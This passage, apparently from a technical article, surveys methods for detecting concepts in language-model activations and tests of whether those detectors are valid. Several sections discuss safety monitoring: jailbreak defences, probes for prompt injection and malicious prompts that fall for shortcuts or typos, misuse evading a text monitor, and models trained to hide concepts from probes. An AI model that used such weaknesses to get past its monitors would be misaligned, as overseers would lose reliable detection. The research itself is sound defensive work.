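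For 1,344 of the concepts, the negative sentences lacked the word. At least one of GPT-2 Large's 414,720 units of the kind examined reached 0.997 for 202 of these concepts (15%). For the other 297 concepts, the negative sentences contained the same word in a different sense, such as "chair" meaning a professor's post instead of a seat. Only 10 of these (3%) had a unit that reached even 0.985. A unit that responds to the word "chair" in any sense would pass the first, easier test, so many of the units found for the 202 concepts may only detect words. Choosing the best of 414,720 units also favours those that scored well by chance, so their scores would probably be a little lower on new sentences.

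The lists of best units can also show which concepts share parts of a network. In RoBERTa-Large, another language model, the top 1% of units for "chair" in the sense of a seat overlapped most with those for "table". The top units for "chair" in the sense of an official position overlapped with those for "fellow" and "director".

Suau and colleagues then set the units that best detected "bird" in GPT-2 Large to the values they usually had when the concept was present. With 40 units set this way, a text beginning "Once upon a time" mentioned a horse. With 60 it mentioned house sparrows, and with 200 it mostly repeated the word "bird". So setting a tiny fraction of the units could change the output, although a few sample texts are weak evidence of how reliably this works.

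Researchers now mostly use directions rather than units, but they can still ask where a concept appears by comparing detectors fitted at different layers.

### Which concepts make up this activation?

Running every detector separately gives a score for each concept, but the scores overlap when the directions are similar. Suppose a model represents "red" along (1, 0) and "apple" along (0.6, 0.8), and the activation for "red apple" is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). The dot products are

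red: (1 × 1.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 1.6

apple: (0.6 × 1.6) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 1.6

Both are too high, since the activation contains one unit of each concept. Decomposition looks instead for weights r and a that rebuild the activation:

r(1, 0) + a(0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

The second number gives 0.8a = 0.8, so a = 1. The first then gives r + 0.6 = 1.6, so r = 1, and decomposition has recovered the correct amounts.

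PaCE, a system by Luo and colleagues, has a dictionary of 40,000 words. For each word, GPT-4 wrote about 30 short scenarios, using facts retrieved from Wikipedia. One scenario for "loyal" is about supporting a best friend through a difficult time. The researchers then used LAT, a method by Zou and colleagues, to fit one direction per word at each of 19 layers, comparing each word's scenarios with those for other words. Because LAT's prompt includes the word, the direction may partly reflect the word itself rather than its meaning.

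The experiments used only the 10,000 most frequent words. The larger of the two models, Llama 2 13B, has activations of 5,120 numbers, so there are more directions than dimensions, and an activation generally has infinitely many exact decompositions. PaCE chooses one by making this quantity as small as possible:

½‖z − Dc‖² + α[τ Σ|cᵢ| + ½(1 − τ) Σcᵢ²]

Here z is the activation, D is the table of concept directions and c is the list of weights. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The rest is an elastic-net penalty. Its sum of absolute weights pushes most weights to exactly zero, and its sum of squares discourages very large ones. Luo and colleagues set the penalty strength α to 0.05, and set τ to 0.95, which puts most of the penalty on the absolute weights. They keep the residual, the part of the activation that the directions don't explain, because it may contain useful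 information such as grammar.

Now add "cherry" to the small dictionary, along (0.8, 0.6). The text doesn't mention cherries, but the dot product is (0.8 × 1.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 1.76, the highest of the three. Decomposition makes the same mistake. One unit of red and one of apple have a total weight of 2, while 0.53 red and 1.33 cherry rebuild the same activation with a total of only 1.87:

| Calculation | Red | Apple | Cherry |
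|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dot products | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.76 |
| Decomposition without cherry in the dictionary | 1 | 1 | – |
| Smallest total weight, with cherry in the dictionary | 0.53 | 0 | 1.33 |

PaCE's full formula, with the settings above, gives almost the same answer (0.51 red, 1.30 cherry and no apple). Preferring the decomposition with the fewest concepts wouldn't help either, since both decompositions use two concepts. A reading therefore depends on the dictionary's other entries, and adding a correct entry can worsen the reading of an unrelated text.

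*SCoCCA* (2026), which decomposes the activations of models that handle images and text, lists three properties of a good decomposition: it rebuilds the activation accurately, uses few concepts, and has directions that match ideas people understand. The "red and cherry" reading can have all three properties and still be wrong.

PaCE was designed to remove concepts by setting their weights to zero and rebuilding the activation. An older method, orthogonal projection, removes everything that lies along the unwanted direction. Removing "red" from (1.6, 0.8) this way leaves (0, 0.8), which has lost part of "apple". If the activation is instead decomposed using only "red" and "apple", removing "red" leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly "apple". But with "cherry" also in the dictionary, the decomposition finds only 0.53 units of red. Removing them leaves about (1.07, 0.8), which is one unit of apple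 plus 0.47 units of red that were counted as part of "cherry".

Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against two Llama 2 models. GPT-4 rated how undesirable each concept was, and PaCE removed the 50 worst. An automatic scorer then rated the safety of the answers. The table gives the results for prompts about physical harm, one of nine categories, and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning:

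| Method | Safety, 7B model | Safety, 13B model | MMLU, 7B model | MMLU, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 22.6% | 13.6% | 43.4% | 54.9% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.0% | 78.0% | 15.4% | 52.1% |
| Subtracting a concept vector | 60.7% | 47.4% | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Orthogonal projection | 74.9% | 51.4% | 34.1% | 52.9% |
| PaCE | 80.8% | 99.3% | 37.1% | 54.1% |

PaCE had the highest safety score in all nine categories on the larger model and in six on the smaller one. It took 45 seconds per answer on the smaller model, compared with 12 for the unaltered model.

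The comparison favours PaCE because it removed 50 concepts, while subtraction and projection removed only "harmful". When PaCE removed only "harmful" from the smaller model, its overall safety score was 57.6%, down from 76.5% with all 50. Luo and colleagues argue that removing 50 concepts without decomposition would distort the activation too much. That is a fair argument for decomposition, but the results don't show how much of PaCE's advantage comes from more accurate weights and how much from removing more concepts.

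These tests also provide little evidence about how well PaCE reads activations. If "murder", "kill" and "violence" are all on the list for removal, it hardly matters which of them gets the weight, but it would matter to someone reading the weights. A reader would also have to determine the sign of each direction, which LAT leaves undetermined, because a positive weight could otherwise mean either more or less of the concept. Removal doesn't require this, since setting a weight to zero works whichever way the direction points. The list of weights may also be long, since the safety score with a different solver rose from 63.1% when it was limited to 50 concepts to 70.8% with 200.

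Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, measured how much the choice of candidates matters, using concepts with names longer than one token. In one example, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and they looked for the concept "black hole" in the activations.

The Concept Lens method first has the model propose candidate names, using words that the activation already seems to favour. To make a vector for each candidate, it tells the model to remember the concept and then gives it an unrelated sentence about Paris. The vector is the model's activations on that sentence minus their usual values. The method then converts the candidate vectors and the activation under study into a form that can be compared between layers, and ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors match the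 activation.

Across five models and two versions of the method, the right concept ranked in the top ten for 23–62% of 2,400 prompts. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates, the figure rose to 80–99%. These figures are generous, because the concept only had to reach the top ten at one of several middle layers. Still, the increase suggests that many of the failures occurred because the right concept was missing from the candidates. A concept missing from a fixed dictionary can't appear in the reading, and a similar one may appear instead.

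### Which concepts would push this output up or down?

A concept can be present in an activation without affecting the output. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to find out which concepts an image classifier's answers are sensitive to.

To ask how stripes affect the answer "zebra", they fit a linear classifier that separates photographs of striped things from random photographs. The concept activation vector v is the classifier's list of weights, which they scale to length 1. For a picture with activation a, let h(a) be the network's score for "zebra". The sensitivity to stripes is

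S = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε as ε approaches 0 = ∇h(a)·v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the activation increases. If it is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. A small step towards stripes would therefore raise the zebra score by about 0.14 times the step's length.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 pictures, the score is 0.8. The size of S doesn't affect the score, so a concept with a very small effect on the model's output for each picture can score as high as one with a large effect.

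Any set of photographs produces a vector, even if the photographs have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with different random photographs each time, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. A single run can be misleading. At the layer just before the class scores, the gradient is the same for every picture, so even a random vector scores either 0 or 1. Over many runs, these scores average out to about 0.5.

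In one layer of an image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test rejected it. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important. Passing the test doesn't establish that an effect is large, because with 500 runs, an average of 0.52 could be enough to pass.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV where they could check what the network relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Removing the captions showed how much each network depended on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people tried to judge this from saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

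Another test of TCAV used a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious disease, and it often misgraded grade 1 cases as 2. A doctor consulted about the results said she would want to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance at grade 1, so the query had found a plausible cause of the error.

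Similar concepts cause as much trouble here as in decomposition. Suppose an output depends only on "red", so that its gradient is (1, 0). The sensitivities are then 1 for red, 0.8 for cherry and 0.6 for apple. All three are positive, although only red matters. Kim and colleagues suggest fitting a concept against similar concepts, such as stripes against dots and meshes, instead of against random examples. In the example, the vector from cherry to red is (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6). Its dot product with the gradient is 0.2, so exchanging some cherry for red would raise the output.

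The same calculation works for a language model if h is its score for a particular next token. It requires one gradient per activation and then one dot product per dictionary entry. Given a direction for each of Atlas's 33,732 concepts, a researcher could find which ones would make a refusal more likely. But a derivative describes only a very small change, and a larger one could have a different effect. Exact attribution is possible in Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs built around named concepts.

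### Which combinations hold now?

Many behaviours that people want to detect are combinations of concepts. Conversations about tax are usually harmless, and so are threats in a crime story, but a model that threatens someone about their taxes may be helping to run a scam. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, detect such cases with logical rules over 23 named concepts. These are some of the rules:

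| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | threatening AND taxation |
| Phishing | creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information) |
| Racist content | creating content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threatening OR hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | creating content AND electoral politics |

The detectors give each concept a probability at every token. A concept counts as present if its probability passes a cut-off anywhere within a window of recent tokens. Suppose the highest probabilities in the window are 0.9 for creating content, 0.7 for telling someone to click, 0.2 for telling someone to provide something and 0.1 for personal information. With a cut-off of 0.5, the phishing rule becomes

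1 AND (1 OR 0 OR 0) = 1

When a rule fires, a reviewer can see which concepts triggered it and on which tokens. Changing the rule does not require retraining the detectors.

To train the detectors, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write texts for each concept. They asked the model under study to think about the concept while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They then trained a small neural network on these activations to score all 23 concepts. Like HatCat's detectors, this network doesn't provide a direction for each concept, so researchers couldn't use it directly for decomposition or TCAV.

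The main test covered nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, an open language model. Each kind had 100 test conversations that broke the rule and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. GAVEL's balanced accuracy, which gives harmful and harmless conversations equal weight, averaged 96%, and its false-alarm rate was at most 2% for each kind of misuse. A classifier trained directly on examples of each misuse averaged 92%. It raised false alarms on 7% of the harmless conversations, and on 35% of the harmless ones in the phishing test.

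GAVEL did worse on everyday conversations, perhaps partly because they can set off any of the nine rules. It raised false alarms on 8.8% of the conversations in one collection and 0.8% in another. At the higher rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 88,000 false alarms.

Combining detectors changes the error rates. If two detectors each give false alarms in 2% of conversations, independently of each other, a rule that joins them with AND will give them in only 0.04%. But misses add up, as they do in HatCat's hierarchy. If each detector catches 95% of true cases, the rule will catch only about 90%. A rule that uses OR instead catches more true cases but gives more false alarms.

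A badly written rule can flag harmless text even when the detectors are perfect. A tax office's genuine warning about a penalty could satisfy the rule for tax scams, and a pupil's essay on how voting works would satisfy the one for election propaganda.

The length of the window matters too. In most of the experiments it covered the whole conversation, so a threat in an opening story could combine with a tax question at the end. A shorter window would prevent this but might miss a scam that develops slowly. The long window probably also helps against users who bury harmful material in harmless chat, since a concept that appears once still counts later. Under this attack, a GPT-4 monitor that read only the text caught as few as 12% of conversations for one kind of misuse, while GAVEL caught over 85% for every kind.

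In *ActivationReasoning*, rules can also add concepts that the dictionary lacks. One rule infers "Golden Gate Bridge" when "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are all active. Other rules can then use the new concept, which allows reasoning in several steps. But the three concepts aren't sufficient to identify the Golden Gate Bridge, because a passage about the Bay Bridge, which also starts in San Francisco, would satisfy the same rule.

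Rules like these also ignore how concepts go together. A passage that pairs Denmark with the krone and Mexico with the peso activates the same four concepts as one that pairs them the wrong way round. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, keep the pairs together by giving each of 2,996 concepts a random list of 4,096 numbers, all either 1 or −1. They join two concepts by multiplying their lists position by position. With lists of four numbers, this might be

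Denmark = (1, −1, 1, −1)

krone = (1, 1, −1, −1)

Denmark × krone = (1, −1, −1, 1)

Multiplying the result by Denmark again gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is krone. Adding a passage's pairs and keeping only the sign of each total gives a list that represents the whole passage. Multiplying that list by Denmark gives one that resembles krone, plus noise from the other pair. With 4,096 numbers, this noise is unlikely to resemble any other concept.

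Bronzini and colleagues trained a neural network to turn a language model's activations into these lists. Their test sentences had new wording but used the same pairs as the training sentences. The network could therefore have memorised that the krone goes with Denmark, instead of reading the connection from the activations. A stricter test would include false pairs, such as Denmark with the peso, and check whether the network outputs them.

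## Does a detector respond to what its name says?

All of these queries depend on the detectors responding to the concepts they are named after. The usual evidence is accuracy on a held-out test set, examples that the researcher set aside before fitting. High accuracy shows that a detector can separate the positive examples in that set from the negative ones, but it may do so using something other than the concept.

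### What else a test score can measure

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Several groups have built probes to detect these attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares such probes with a classifier that uses none of the model's activations, only seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. On the standard test, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 in applications it was trained on and 0.91–0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97–1.00.

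The classifier did so well because the attacks in this test come at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer. The researchers compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same conversation without the injected text. The classifier's score fell to 0.65–0.75, while the probes had a median of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones. The probes therefore did detect something about the injections, but much less than a score near 1 would suggest.

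Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar shortcut in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end with a space. A probe that reads the last token could use this difference without detecting anything about style.

A held-out test can't expose such shortcuts if its examples come from the same source as the training examples, because the same shortcuts work on both sets. This is a particular concern when one language model writes both, as GPT-4o did for the Toronto group.

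The negatives can also be too easy. A detector can distinguish envious characters from train timetables while responding to very little that is specific to envy. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that the label can be predicted from the words alone on many public safety datasets, and that probes scored almost perfectly on some of them after only 32 examples.

They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, in which the two texts share every word except those that decide the label. One true statement is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and the false version has "United States Marine Corps" instead. In another pair, someone asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes" at home, and in the harmless version they ask about "stage money notes".

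Probes needed far more examples on these datasets. For true and false statements, Wu and Wei fitted this formula to the results for a large probe that reads every layer of the Qwen2.5 models:

floor = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

Here the error is 1 − AUROC, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and D is the number of labelled examples. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the error has a floor of about 0.10. The AUROC is about 0.54 with 144 examples, which is hardly better than guessing, and about 0.90 with a million. A simpler probe that read only the last token got close to its floor with fewer examples. Some of the error comes from the model rather than the probe, because truth is an unusually demanding concept that requires the model to have stored facts such as where Bruce Darnell served. But the results show that a number of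 examples that seems ample with easy negatives can be far too small with hard ones.

### Control tasks

The Toronto group used small probes and shuffled labels to check that their detectors had not just learned the concept from the examples. Hewitt and Liang had already invented a stricter check, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech.

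In their control task, every word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. "Cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The gap between the two accuracies is the selectivity that Jullien and colleagues later measured for DOLCE's categories:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
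|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network's low selectivity makes its accuracy much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

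Unlike shuffled labels, these labels stay the same for each word, so a probe can score well by memorising them. If it learns to label "cat" as an adverb, that answer will also be correct in the test set.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one label, so the ideal control probe simply memorises each word's label. The objection has some merit, because low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to encode the labels given the activations. This measure reflects both how accurately the probe predicts the labels and how hard they are to learn.

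A control can also test for one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probes might be responding only to position. As a control, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. For an envy detector, the equivalent control would shuffle labels among texts on the same subject. If the control did nearly as well as the real detector, the detector would probably be responding to the subject.

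### Rare concepts and false alarms

Like the buffet neuron, a detector for a rare concept can be wrong most of the time when it fires, even if it has learned the right concept. Suppose that it fires on 95% of the tokens where its concept is present (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 95% of the others (its specificity). If the concept is present in 1 of every 1,000 tokens, then in a million tokens:

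true alarms = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

share of alarms that are right = 950 / 50,900 ≈ 1.9%

This detector would be 95% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is that low would require testing the detector on about 3,000 independent negatives and getting no false alarms.

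Suppose a dictionary about as large as HatCat's runs 8,000 such detectors at once. Nearly all of their concepts will be absent from any given token, so about 8,000 × 0.05 = 400 detectors will fire falsely on each one. A list of every detector that fired would be mostly false alarms. Ranking the scores helps only if the concepts that are present score higher than all of the false alarms.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem either, because it averages over all cut-offs, most of which give far too many false alarms. For example, if the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 catches fewer than half of the positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

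### AxBench

AxBench, the benchmark Wu and colleagues used in the earlier comparison of fitting methods, also tests whether the same methods can steer a model. It has four tasks, one for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters). Each task has 500 concepts, with 144 training examples and about 72 test examples per concept.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering instructions while working the concept into each answer. The Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives by answering other instructions in its usual way. A detector trained on these examples could take two shortcuts. It could learn to tell GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. It could also learn the type of text, because the positives use instructions from whichever of three genres (text, code or maths) suits the concept, while the negatives mix all three. A detector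 for a programming concept could therefore reject most of the negatives by recognising code.

The test set also includes hard negatives, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but lack it. To make one, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, finds an unrelated sense of one of them, and writes an answer that uses the word in that sense. For ambition, it might use "drive" in a text about driving a car. Because GPT-4o-mini writes these texts too, a detector that only recognised its writing would fail on them. But GPT-4o-mini is told to reject any sense that overlaps with the concept at all, so the hard negatives test whether a detector confuses two senses of a word, not whether it can tell envy from jealousy or admiration.

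For steering, GPT-4o-mini rated each output 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. These are the main results, averaged over the four tasks:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
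|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Best fine-tuning method (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one vector to detect the concept and also to make the model produce the positive examples when the vector is added to its activations. The prompting method uses GPT-4o-mini for both tasks. For detection, GPT-4o-mini rates the concept's presence. For steering, it writes an extra instruction that tells the Gemma model to include the concept.

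The top three detectors do not differ significantly, so a builder who only wants detection can use difference-in-means, the simplest of them. Prompting was by far the best method for steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than an SAE feature. This fits the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, in which the best weights for detecting a concept pointed away from the model's own direction for it.

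Wu and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.695 when they detected each concept with the SAE feature whose label had supplied it. The average rose to 0.917 when they used the training examples to pick the best feature, which is still only about as good as counting words. Most of the SAEs' shortfall in detection therefore seems to come from poor labels or a poor choice of feature, and Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels are part of the cause.

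A dictionary can also have a high average score when some of its entries don't work, so anyone using a single entry needs the score for that entry. Agarwal found that easy concepts scored close to 1 and hard grammatical ones close to 0.5. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network didn't fix the hard ones.

Wu and colleagues also used difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 to build much larger dictionaries, with vectors for about 16,000 SAE labels. They then trained a language model to predict a concept's ReFT-r1 vector from its description alone, leaving the 500 AxBench concepts out of the training. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, the predicted vectors for those 500 concepts had an average AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.966 for vectors fitted to examples. The predicted vectors steered less well, scoring 0.466 compared with 0.630. In another experiment, they converted vectors from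 the smaller model into vectors for the larger one with a single table of weights and an offset, and the converted vectors reached an AUROC of 0.974.

If these results hold up, a builder could add an entry by describing it, or move a dictionary to a new model without refitting every entry. But all the positive examples in these experiments came from the same procedure. A vector that partly detected GPT-4o-mini's style would work equally well for a concept held out of training, so the scores may overstate how much the predicted vectors capture about each concept.

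### Do SAE features make better detectors?

Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAEs a better chance by letting a probe combine several features. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the yes and no examples and fitted a logistic probe to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly.

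With enough methods to choose from, one will do best on any test set by luck. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the five standard methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method with the highest validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

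SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, with up to 95% of the examples in one class, or with up to half of the labels flipped. The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful in these difficult conditions, because a small set of meaningful features should be harder to overfit.

When the researchers took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat a last-token probe on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The last-token probe had less of the text to work with, and when the researchers added a standard probe that could also combine tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that studies with better results for SAEs often differ in how they combine tokens, choose features and set up the comparison, so they need not contradict this one.

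Later results mostly support the findings of Kantamneni and colleagues about detection. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose features are known exactly. Ordinary probes had an average F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly outperforms older SAEs on another benchmark, but only marginally across the 113 tasks.

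The evidence on steering is more favourable to SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabelled features using the tags that people attach to their questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The best-matched features steered about as well as LoRA, one of AxBench's fine-tuning methods, though not as well as prompting. However, the paper chose the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site and layer. AxBench specifies the concepts in advance, which is a harder test and closer to what a dictionary builder needs.

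*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers the strongest defence of SAEs. It argues that the negative results all concern concepts the researcher has already named, while SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to name. For example, researchers have used them to find which properties of a headline predict how many people will click on it. An unreliable feature does less harm in this sort of work, because people can label the headlines directly for the property it suggests and check whether that property predicts clicks.

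I think this is right, but named-concept dictionaries consist of known concepts, so the evidence favours fitting their detectors to labelled examples. SAEs can still help identify concepts to add.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

A name like "envy" implies that the detector will work on envy in any text, including kinds of text missing from the training data. Fomin (2026) tested this for probes that detect malicious prompts in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts. The usual method mixes all the datasets before splitting them into training and test examples. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with this method. When Fomin left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

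Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a probe could often classify a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the right dataset from SAE features 96.6% of the time. Part of the drop may have another cause, since leaving out a dataset can also remove a kind of attack that no other dataset contains. But a monitor will also have to detect new kinds of attack, so 0.912 is still the more realistic figure.

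Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes often performed worse than logistic probes on the raw activations in eight tasks with altered test data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". An SAE feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations of them. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so a more accurate name would be "the English words 'living room'".

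Much smaller changes can also reduce a detector's accuracy. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added an average of 3.3 typing errors to each message, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop instead of a question mark. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their probe's detection rate for malicious prompts fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a researcher who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

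The probe read a single token at the end of the message. A typo changes the activation sharply where it occurs, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a short, fixed text after the message and read the activation there, which reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6. Averaging the last 16 tokens also worked well for these errors, but it still lost 4.5 points when they put a typo in every second word.

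Some detectors do work under conditions they were not fitted on. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models trained to hide one of five concepts. Probes fitted under one combination of prompt and training method could often identify the hidden concept under other combinations.

### How the examples change the vector

These failures occur because the choice of examples affects the direction a detector learns. Suppose a model represents envy along (1, 0) and wealth along (0, 1). One researcher uses envious texts about rich neighbours as positives, with an average activation of (3, 2), and weather reports as negatives, with an average of (0, 0). Difference-in-means gives the vector (3, 2). Another researcher uses the same positives, but the negatives are texts about contented people with rich neighbours, with an average of (0, 2). The vector is then (3, 0).

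Both detectors are named "envy" and can do perfectly on test sets made in the same way as their training sets, but the name fits only the second. The first vector gives a score of 8 to a text about a contented millionaire, at (0, 4), and only 6 to one about a child who envies a friend's drawing, at (2, 0). The second vector gives them 0 and 6.

Collecting more examples of the same kind won't reveal a bias in their source. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that part-of-speech probes fitted to separate halves of one dataset gave highly consistent results. That rules out sampling chance, but both halves would share any bias in the source.

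Fomin's method looks for such bias by comparing a probe's weights before and after removing each dataset. The retention of a weight is

retention = smallest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

If an SAE feature has a weight of 0.8 with all the datasets, 0.7 without one of them and −0.2 without another, its retention is −0.2 / 0.8 = −0.25. Without that last dataset, the feature would count as evidence of a harmless prompt rather than an attack. Fomin classed 28–44% of the most important features as shortcuts of this kind. Reweighting the examples and several other standard remedies did not close the gap in performance, so collecting examples from more varied sources is probably the better solution.

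### Testing one dictionary entry

For an envy detector, these findings suggest the following test. The numbers are reasonable minimums rather than an established standard.

1. Write down what counts as envy, then fix the detector's weights, layer, token rule and cut-off before anyone looks at the test texts.
2. Collect at least 200 positive texts from three sources that played no part in training, such as novels, online forums and a different language model. Have two people label each text, and report the detection rate for each source separately.
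3. Collect at least as many hard negatives. Some should use related words in another sense ("a green door"), and others should be about neighbouring concepts such as jealousy, admiration and ambition. Include texts that have the usual circumstances of envy without the feeling, such as a rival with twice as many followers.
4. Write 100 minimal pairs. For example, "She felt sick whenever she passed her sister's new house" could become "She felt proud whenever she passed her sister's new house". Count how often the envious version scores higher. Guessing would give 50%.
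5. Run the same tests on a classifier that counts words and on one that sees only length, punctuation and position. Also fit a control probe with labels shuffled among texts on the same subject. If any of these comes close to the detector, the detector may be using the same shortcut.
6. Refit the detector without each of its training sources in turn. Check whether its score on the missing source drops and whether the vector changes much.
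7. Add typos to the test texts, paraphrase them and translate them, then score them again with the same cut-off.
8. Run the detector on a million tokens of ordinary text and have people check 200 of its alarms, chosen at random. If the detector is like the one in the earlier calculation, only about four of them will be right.

Nobody could do all of this by hand for 8,000 entries. A builder could run the automatic parts on every entry and the full test on a random sample, and mark the rest as untested. A detector that passes on ordinary text may still fail if someone trains the model against it.

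## Does the model use the concept that the detector finds?

Even a detector that passes all of these tests may detect information that the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with small language networks that predate today's models. They trained the networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one set of networks, they used only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and was useless for the task.

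A probe could still distinguish past from present tense in these networks' activations 78–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, the figure was 80–83%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. But when Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, the probe was still right 61–63% of the time.

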